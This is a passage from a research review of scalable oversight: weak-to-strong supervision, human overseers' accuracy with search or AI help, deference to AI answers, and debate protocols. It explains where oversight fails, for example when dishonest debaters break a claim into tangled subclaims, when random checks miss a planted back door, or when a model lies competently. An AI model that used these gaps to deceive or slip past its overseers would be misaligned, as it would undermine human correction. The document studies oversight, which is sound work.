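Small models have since improved a great deal. In the 2026 experiments of *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Qwen3-1.7B criticised the larger Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 competition mathematics problems. Alone, the small model solved 40% on the first attempt and the large one 71.7%. With the small model's criticism, the large one solved 75%, or two more problems. The gains were bigger on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 77.8% of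 items alone and 90.8% with criticism, counting an item as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded.

It also scored 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, wherever they could find one. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a second try, and the comparison doesn't include a run where the strong model revised without a critique. The training version of the method also requires knowing the right answers, because it keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct.

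Small models can act as judges too, though with uneven results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had language models judge solutions to programming problems. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was 7 to 14 points more accurate when a second AI could contest the solution than when only the solution's author argued for it. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing. A 20-billion-parameter judge from another family did not gain significantly either, so size can't be the whole explanation.

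The old reason for a mute supervisor is therefore much weaker than it was, at least for critics of a few billion parameters. Yet the supervisor in Anthropic's 2026 experiments, Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat, had only half a billion parameters and taught a 4-billion-parameter student. Anthropic said it chose this pair because the gap between the models was substantial, the small one did better than chance on the test tasks, and both were small enough for fast experiments. These are good reasons to use the pair for studying generalisation, but they have no bearing on whether the supervisor resembles a person.

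### Where the separation breaks down

The argument for holding the overseer fixed needs more than a difference in aims. It needs the two kinds of improvement to be separable in fact. For a given student and training method, the student's accuracy would then depend only on the label accuracy $a$:

$$\text{student accuracy} = G(a)$$

If the student's accuracy depends only on the overseer's accuracy $a$, research on scalable oversight could raise $a$, research on generalisation could improve $G$, and a developer could combine the results later. If it also depends on the structure of the overseer's errors, $s$, the relation is $G(a, s)$. Changing the overseer then changes both $a$ and $s$, so a curve measured with a small model's mistakes may not apply to an assisted person's.

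The evidence that $s$ matters comes from the OpenAI team's own experiments. Besides varying which items carried the errors, as described earlier, the team ran a simpler test on science questions. They gave the weak supervisor, a linear classifier, only some of the features in a model's internal representation of each question. The student was a linear classifier with all the features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the team instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random noise to the original supervisor's labels, the student was roughly as accurate as that supervisor, so it had filtered out the noise and kept the supervisor's mistakes.

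They also made it trivial for the student to copy the weak supervisor on the ordinary language tasks, by ending each prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. So the benefit of a training method also depends on the structure of the supervisor's errors, which matters to anyone who hopes to develop the methods now and replace the overseer later.

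Theoretical work supports the same view. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews results in which the student gains because it cannot fit the weak model's mistakes, or gains more when the two models are more mismatched, though much of this theory covers only linear models. EleutherAI likewise says that weak-to-strong generalisation in the standard experiment depends on the student not being too good at predicting its supervisor's labels.

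Help from an AI could easily change how predictable an overseer's mistakes are. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 code changes. Working alone and in a hurry, she misjudges 25, more or less at random, and a student model trained on many such verdicts averages out most of the errors and misjudges 10. With an AI assistant, she misjudges only 15, but all 15 contain a hidden concurrency bug that the assistant never notices. The student learns this pattern and misjudges the same 15. The assistant has made the student five percentage points less accurate, even though it made the labels ten points more accurate.

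The opposite could just as easily happen. A test suite might remove a systematic error and leave only scattered ones, in which case the student would improve more than the labels did.

Burns and colleagues did not claim that only label accuracy matters. They listed the effect of different label biases among their open questions, and remarked that random errors, which are easy to learn to ignore, are very unlike the human errors they ultimately wanted to study. Their separation holds as an account of what they set out to measure, but it does not justify assuming that the results would carry over to an overseer with tools and an assistant.

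### Three points of dispute

What remains in dispute is empirical, and it comes down to three questions.

1. Do effort and help raise the overseer's accuracy on items beyond her own ability? The floor argument needs them to. Extra time will presumably repair slips on items she could have judged anyway, and this alone can lift her average. Oversight of a more capable model depends on the items she would still get wrong after a long unaided look.

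2. Does training turn the overseer's responsiveness into error? Those who find the experiment too optimistic need it to, at least often enough to outweigh the benefits. The figure to watch is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer approves, measured before and after developers train the model on her approval. Elasky and colleagues explain why this kind of error is the worse one for training: approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. Both sides could be right here. An overseer with an assistant might be more accurate than a small model on outputs written before training, and less accurate on outputs written after it.

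3. Do better labels reach the student? The case for studying generalisation separately needs a gain in label accuracy to carry over in much the same way whoever produced the labels. A direct test would train the same student on the same items twice, once on a person's unaided verdicts and once on her assisted ones, and compare the two results with an unchanged ceiling. If the assisted verdicts contain mistakes that the student finds easy to copy, some of the improvement will be lost in training.

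## Does more time and outside information make overseers more accurate?

A developer who pays for labels can buy many quick verdicts or a few careful ones, just as the engineer could give two minutes each to a hundred changes or spend her afternoon on one change to the payment system. Whether the careful labels are worth their price depends on how much a student gains from better labels and whether people who take more time produce them. Mallen and Belrose measured the student's gain but assumed that more time produces better labels.

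### What good labels are worth to a student

The cheap labels came from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and were priced at a tenth of the correct ones. The student was Llama 3 8B. The table gives the best mixture of the two kinds of label at each budget, averaged over three question-answering tasks, when the student trained on the cheap labels first and then the correct ones.

| Budget (units) | Student's accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Weak labels as a share of spending |
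|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 0.9 | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 0.3 | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0 | 0% |

The last column follows from the prices if the developer spends the whole budget. At 257 units, the developer buys nine weak labels for every correct one. Nine weak labels cost slightly less than one correct label, so about half the money goes to each kind. At 1,025 units, the developer buys three weak labels for every seven correct ones, and the weak ones take up very little of the money. The share of 0.3 therefore fits well with the earlier result, averaged over five tasks, that correct labels alone were best from about 1,024 units.

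The best mix of labels depends on the cost and quality of the weak ones. When weak labels cost half a unit, the best share of them was already zero at a budget of 1,025 units. When a better small model supplied the weak labels, mixing helped less because those labels were more effective on their own.

The student's size also matters. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% with fewer than twenty labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because they could not control how OpenAI's service trains that model. If the pattern holds, developers of more capable systems will need fewer labels and can take more care over each.

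Uncertainty sampling, which gets correct labels only for the items the student is least sure of, barely changed these results. It gave a small gain at 257 units, matched plain training at the other budgets in the table, and never helped with weak labels at half a unit.

With human labellers, the gain might be even smaller. The items a strong student is unsure about are probably hard for people too. In the experiment, one unit of budget always produced a correct label, however hard the item, but a developer who pays a person for an hour's work has no such guarantee.

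### What twenty minutes of research bought

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid people to do this kind of careful checking. In the second of their two studies, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, a participant:

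1. gave a first estimate of the probability that each answer was right;
2. read an answer and supporting argument from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always correct, and revised the estimate;
3. researched the question online for about twenty minutes, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

The model's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants who researched those answers judged them correctly 74% of the time, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer. The 5,088 verdicts cost about $89,000 before bonuses, at $17.50 a question.

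Half the participants also received research questions that the same model had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert.

Between reading the model's answer and finishing their research, participants without the list roughly doubled, on average, the odds they gave to the correct answer. But that average includes the three quarters of questions on which the model was right. When it was wrong, participants were more confident in its answer after their research than before. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had picked up some evidence of its mistakes, but not enough to do better than simply accepting its answers.

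The paper suggests that people became more confident in the model's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. One of the paper's Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked up those words would find that the model had translated them correctly, but that wouldn't help them tell which option was right.

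Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a second wave, 39 of the participants could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer and were explicitly allowed to research for longer than twenty minutes, though few did. The group scored 74 to 75%, and their confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose.

A smaller study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found something similar. Participants changed their answers in only 3 of 47 instances. Some became more confident and gave checking sources as one reason.

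Looking things up may still help. Recchia and colleagues also asked ten people to answer the questions with web search alone, without seeing the model's answer, and they scored 73%. In the paper's first study, people facing similar questions initially scored 55% unaided, barely better than guessing. The comparison is rough because the search group was small and not randomly assigned, but it suggests that searching improved accuracy substantially. This is the best support here for the floor argument, which depends on outside information helping with questions that overseers can't answer on their own.

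The ten also varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. *CANDY* (2025) similarly found that people who fact-checked Chinese claims with a search engine were about 69% to 86% accurate, depending on their education and the set of claims. How much a search engine helps therefore depends heavily on who is using it.

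Two sources that are each right about 74% of the time should do better together if they make different mistakes and the reader can tell which one to trust. Recchia's participants gained nothing from having both the web and the model. They may have used the web mostly to confirm the model's answers.

### What a slower check catches

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested people on an easier task than researching unfamiliar law, because the answer was always in a document. An AI had extracted facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30% of the facts with plausible errors and asked 162 members of the public to mark each fact right or wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw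 an AI-written explanation.

| What participants could consult | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI-written explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column is the false positive rate, worked out from the two columns before it. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

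$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{accepted} - \text{accuracy} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

The formula works because accuracy and acceptance both count the right answers a participant accepts, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers.

The extra time did little for overall accuracy. Readers of the full article took 13 seconds longer per answer than readers of the paragraphs and were less than three points more accurate, a difference that could be chance. Longer reading seems to help when the evidence is scattered. Full-article readers gained more on answers that drew on several parts of the text, such as a list of threats to the animal, although even there their lead over the paragraph readers was not statistically significant. What people could consult made no difference on single facts, such as where the study took place.

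The groups differed much more in the kinds of errors they made than in overall accuracy. People who read the explanations were only five points less accurate than those with the full article, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers, along with nearly all the right ones. The AI had been prompted to justify each answer whether or not it was correct, so this result is a warning about that kind of help, not about tools in general. The paragraph readers rejected more right answers but caught the most wrong ones. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, the benefit of catching more wrong answers would probably outweigh the two or three points of accuracy the paragraph readers lost.

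In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In both rounds, the experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. Time pressure made their unaided estimates less accurate, and the AI's help offset some of this loss. However, in about 7% of the AI-aided assessments, an expert followed the AI and got wrong an image they had judged correctly alone. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and the experts more reliant on the AI.

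More time helps trained people doing a familiar task, but it doesn't reliably make people more sceptical of an AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two earlier experiments with seemingly conflicting results. In one, the AI's recommendation came first, and people under time pressure found it harder to move away from it. In the other, people made their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to abandon it for the AI's. Perhaps extra time makes people more willing to move away from whichever answer came first. That would fit Recchia's participants, who gave their own estimate, saw the model's answer and then spent twenty minutes moving towards it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people also thought for longer when the stakes were higher, and they tended, if anything, to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong.

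### Too much to check

The participants in these experiments had a fixed number of items and enough time to judge them all, which an overseer of a working AI system usually does not. At twenty minutes an item, she can judge 120 items in a forty-hour week. The largest budget in Mallen and Belrose's table, 4,097 correct labels for a single yes/no task, would take her about 34 weeks.

Employers also try to limit checking time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which a company showed some code reviewers AI-written fixes responding to their comments. Those reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. The company considered this a setback and collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, which eliminated the delay. The trial did not measure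 whether the extra time helped reviewers catch bugs.

Scientists make similar choices. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated AI-written reviews of research papers, and some of the reviews criticized the papers' code. One scientist said that reading code would take substantial time and that they did not do it regularly. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

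Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this pressure in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Multiplying output by comment rate suggests, roughly, that reviewers were writing about as many comments per contributor as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

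Comment counts measure attention imperfectly, because automated reviewers may now catch the small faults that people used to comment on. The study also does not show that more bugs got through. But if human attention has stayed about constant, checking one change more thoroughly means checking the others less.

This may not matter much for training, because a developer can train a student on a small, carefully labelled sample and rely on the student to generalise. The results with larger students suggest that a small sample may be enough. It matters a great deal when overseers are approving work, because the outputs outside the sample go into use unchecked.

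The overseer can still use a random sample to estimate how bad the unchecked outputs are. If a fraction $q$ of all outputs is faulty, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing wrong is

$$(1 - q)^n$$

Setting this to 5% gives the rule of thumb that about $3/q$ clean checks are enough to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below $q$. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the rule to decide when people can safely skip review, and calculates that 140 clean checks put the error rate below 2.1%. An overseer who spends an hour on each item would need about 300 hours of clean checks to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

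The rule assumes that she notices every fault she looks at. If she catches only 74% of them, roughly what the readers of the full article managed, 140 clean checks support only a bound of about 3%. If she catches 40%, as the readers of the AI's explanations did, the bound is about 5%. Random checks are also likely to miss rare but serious faults. If one output in ten thousand contains a deliberate back door, 140 random checks have about a 1.4% chance of including such an output.

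### When the frozen supervisor understates human judgement

A frozen supervisor will tend to understate what a human overseer can do when a document or test can settle a claim and the overseer has time to use it. Examples are the engineer's failing test of the refund code and the search that seems to have raised novices' accuracy from 55% to 73% on law and surgery. It is unknown how large the understatement is, because none of these experiments had a small model label the same items as the people.

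The human overseer's advantage shrinks when no source contains the answer, such as whether a software design will still be workable in five years. Extra hours then give her more chances to find support for what the AI has told her. Her advantage also shrinks when she has two minutes to review eight hundred lines of code. Her verdict then depends on little more than the text in front of her, so a fixed function of that text is a reasonable model of her judgment. The frozen supervisor could even be more thorough than she is, since it won't skip lines after reading a comment that an earlier step has validated the input.

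These limits also affect the price of good labels. Mallen and Belrose's cheap labels on MMLU were 70.2% accurate and cost a tenth as much as labels that were always right. Recchia's freelancers were 74% accurate after twenty minutes of paid research. The questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but few developers would pay ten times as much for four more points of accuracy. If human labels like these replaced the datasets' answers, careful labels would probably become the better purchase only at a budget far higher than 1,025 units.

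## Does help from a stronger AI make overseers more accurate?

An overseer can settle some doubts with documents and tests, but searching takes time and many questions aren't answered in any document. A second AI might help with both problems. The engineer reviewing the payment change could ask one where the refund code is most likely to fail, and within seconds get a suspect line that she can test herself. But she could also get a fluent, mistaken reassurance. In theory, such help should work much better than it has with people so far.

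### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

Many answers are easier to check than to find. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, language models that solved 60% to 74% of a set of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged a proposed solution. Some of that difference is luck, since a yes/no verdict is easier to guess than a working program.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked how far this advantage could stretch. They borrowed from computational complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory a computer needs to answer them. In place of the human judge they put a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What such a program can settle depends on the help it gets:

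- Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P.
- If one AI may hand it an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check.
- If two AIs argue opposite sides over many turns, and both play perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes.

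Finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is a problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems far harder than any in NP, but nobody has proved it.

The extra power comes from the alternation of turns:

$$\exists x_0\; \forall x_1\; \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $H$ is the judge's verdict on the whole exchange. The formula means that Alice can open with a statement $x_0$ and answer whatever Bob replies, at every turn, so that the judge accepts her claim. If her claim is false, Bob always has a reply that defeats it.

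Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many lie below 500. If she gives the true figure, 95, her total implies 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73, and her opponent, Bob, disputes that count. She then has to split the upper half in the same way. After about ten steps the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. For a range of $2^{300}$ numbers, too many to check one by one, about 300 steps are enough.

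The judge in this theorem is a kind of frozen supervisor, because $H$ is one fixed rule. But unlike the labeller in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, it reads the debate, which is the input $m$ in the earlier formula. So in theory a supervisor can gain a great deal from help without learning or trying harder. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, an image classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by revealing pixels.

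The complexity result is an analogy, as its inventors stress. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is always right about the last small claim. Whether debate works for people depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

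### Arguments too tangled to refute

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for code. One AI writes a large change, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, and the second disputes one call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version, so the human judge only has to look up a version number.

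This works because the critic can find the faulty step. A dishonest author can prevent that by breaking an easy question into many hard subclaims. Suppose one of a hundred subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The critic may know that the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because the rules require it to point at the flaw and a guess will usually be wrong. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in experiments Barnes reported in 2020.

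One remedy, proposed by Brown-Cohen and others in 2024, is to require the author to write out the complete argument in steps a person can judge, so that nothing remains hidden. But for a large code change, the author would have to document how and why every piece works. This gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge sees only a small part of the argument.

The 2025 protocol gives the two sides different jobs:

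1. The prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says in which direction Bob's probability is wrong.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

Bob no longer has to find the false step. If Alice's argument is convoluted, he can assign low probabilities to many of its parts, and she cannot show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using an amount of computation comparable to hers.

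The protocol can reject true claims when the arguments for them are sensitive to small errors in probability. Suppose an argument has fifty independent steps that must all hold, and Bob gives each a 98% chance. The conclusion then has a 36% chance, compared with 95% if he gave each step 99.9%, so small doubts about each step are enough to defeat the argument. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not flip when the probabilities shift slightly. If there is none, the judge rejects a true claim, which is safer than accepting a false one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier version's definition of stability and an error in its main theorem.

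The proof takes the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as given. It does not cover cases where one side persuades the judge to give a wrong answer at the last step, so experiments with people need to test whether that happens.

### People with a model against people alone

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Participants answered multiple-choice questions by chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant they knew was unreliable, without using the web. Some questions came from the MMLU exam benchmark. The others came from the QuALITY dataset and tested comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which participants could not finish reading within the five-minute limit.

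| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone (best result) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone by about ten points or more, which is the result sandwiching experiments are designed to find. However, each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped the best performer from each group because those two did better unaided than the model. Sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply, but dropping these two also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a superhuman system would, but they seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by an average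 of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

Help also raised people's average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. When the researchers pooled the participants' votes, 84 of the 100 MMLU questions reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and the pooled answer was right on 81% of those questions.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one, and a replication showed a larger gap (3.6 against 5.8). If cross-examining the model produced the gain, one might expect people who ended with the right answer to have sent more messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. Message counts are weak evidence for this, because people probably also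 send more messages about hard questions, which they get wrong more often anyway.

A rough calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. An unaided score of 57.2% implies that $k$ is about 0.43. Now let her accept the model's answer instead of guessing. The model, when asked directly, was right on 57.2% of MMLU questions, so her expected score is

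$$k + (1-k)\,m = 0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756$$

The real participants scored 75.4%. They could have reached that figure without judging any arguments, if they knew different things from the model and could tell which answers they knew. The match between the calculation and their score is too close to take literally, since the model was presumably worse on the questions people found hard. On QuALITY the same calculation gives about 72%, nearly five points below what people achieved. The reanalysis found no relation between message counts and accuracy there either. Participants in that task checked the model by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for the quotation in the story.

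### When people know almost nothing themselves

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their participants could barely answer, to see whether people could use a model without relying on their own knowledge. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, questioned an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes, and gave a final estimate. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four questions. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself.

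People's estimated accuracy rose from about 56% to 69% in the study's statistical model, but their actual final accuracy of 71% was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting the AI's answer. The second study, in which people could search the web, had similar results.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. In an exploratory analysis, they were clearly more accurate on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong. The arguments seem to have worked mainly by making people more sceptical of the model's answer. On average, participants who had read them multiplied their odds on that answer by about three, compared with about five for those who had not. The planned test showed no sign that the arguments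 made people better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

The readers of both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the model was usually right and the other group trusted it more. Their scepticism may still be useful in an overseer whose verdicts train a model, since approving a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

Participants beat the model's first answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model itself had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, since a model that is consistently wrong, or one that lies competently, would not contradict itself.

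### Debates, critiques and evidence

In reading-comprehension experiments, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not, and its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, according to Elasky and colleagues' review of the literature. Two studies by Parrish and colleagues in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. So some of debate's benefit comes from debaters finding the relevant sentence for the judge, which a good search tool might also do.

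Human judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. They report that debate significantly outperformed consultancy overall. Among the sceptics, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the gap between the final scores was not significant. The debate group started almost three points ahead, and its gain was only two points larger. The effect on confidence was clearer. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

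Judging a critique may be easier than judging an answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were worse than the AI at answering the questions. On Chinese college-entrance mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were right 46.09% of the time, and people who criticised those answers were right 53.12% of the time. People who judged the model's own critiques were right 56.25% of the time, almost nine points more often than the critiques themselves. Judging critiques was also faster on some tasks. On an English exam it took about 15 minutes, compared with about 22 for answering. The percentages are consistent with samples of 128 judgements. If so, the seven-point gain from criticising the model's answers amounts to nine judgements, and the result needs a larger trial.

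*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on a task that developers already pay people to do. Raters recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI rater that searched the web 87.7%.

But the AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it might be wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The researchers then tried ten kinds of AI assistance for the human raters. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much, but showing only search results and selected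 quotations avoided this and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. If people were still judging the same 280 sentences, their accuracy on these must have risen to about 85%.

That is the strongest evidence from humans that help from an AI can make an overseer more accurate than either would be alone. The AI was less accurate than the raters on those sentences, but the evidence it found still improved their accuracy. The "correct" labels came from other, more careful human raters, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions no person can answer. And once the raters had become better at the task through practice, even the evidence-only help stopped working.

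Most experiments have had worse results. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than the person alone when the person was stronger.

### When a model takes the judge's seat

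Elasky and colleagues got uneven results with language-model judges, and they offer an explanation of when a critic helps. They used programming problems and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about coloured grids. In *open consultancy*, the stronger model defends a solution it chose. Debate adds a second copy of that model, the critic, which decides whether it agrees and argues for its view.

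The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which a review of transcripts found that the judge had worked through the problem or tested a claim itself.

| Debater and judge | Share solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
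|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair halved, to 7.3 points, when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of good solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

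For debate to help, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to test. In the two failing pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had no advantage to pass on. The judge in those pairs also tended to report what each side had said, and it did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken, as the last column shows. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, these five pairings cannot show which one matters more.

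The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, however much checking they did. On average, a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. A judge is worth adding when the critic might be lying, but these critics had no training that rewarded deception.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. This fits poorly with the complexity argument, in which each additional turn lets the judge settle harder questions, because an answer followed by one objection is only the second step. Perhaps programming problems don't need more turns, since a single input on which a solution fails shows that it is wrong. Longer debates may help on problems where the objections themselves need answering, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

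A model acting as a judge may not behave as a person would. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) claims such a difference in its title. If that holds generally, experiments with small-model judges understate how much people gain from debate, and a frozen stand-in would be too pessimistic even when given a transcript to read. But one set-up in that work instructs the judge model to start from a given belief and respond from that perspective throughout. The model may keep the belief because it is following the instruction, whereas a person who starts with the same belief is free to drop it.

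### When help becomes deference

An overseer benefits from an AI when it gives her something she can check with abilities she already has, such as a quotation to find in the story, an input on which the program fails, or a version number. Her accuracy can then exceed her unaided level, and sometimes the AI's. If she gets only the AI's opinion and its reasons, she merely defers. Deference can also raise her accuracy far above her unaided level, as it did for the participants who moved from 56% to 69%. But if she always agrees with the AI, her verdicts are useless as training labels because they only repeat the model's own answers.

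So a comparison with her unaided score is too easy a test. Suppose the AI is right on a share $m$ of questions, she catches a share $c$ of its wrong answers, and she mistakenly rejects a share $r$ of its right ones. Her accuracy is

$$m(1-r) + (1-m)\,c$$

and it exceeds $m$, what she would score by agreeing every time, only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

If a model is right 75% of the time, an overseer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to be more accurate than if she accepted every answer. This threshold rises to 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time, and 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time.

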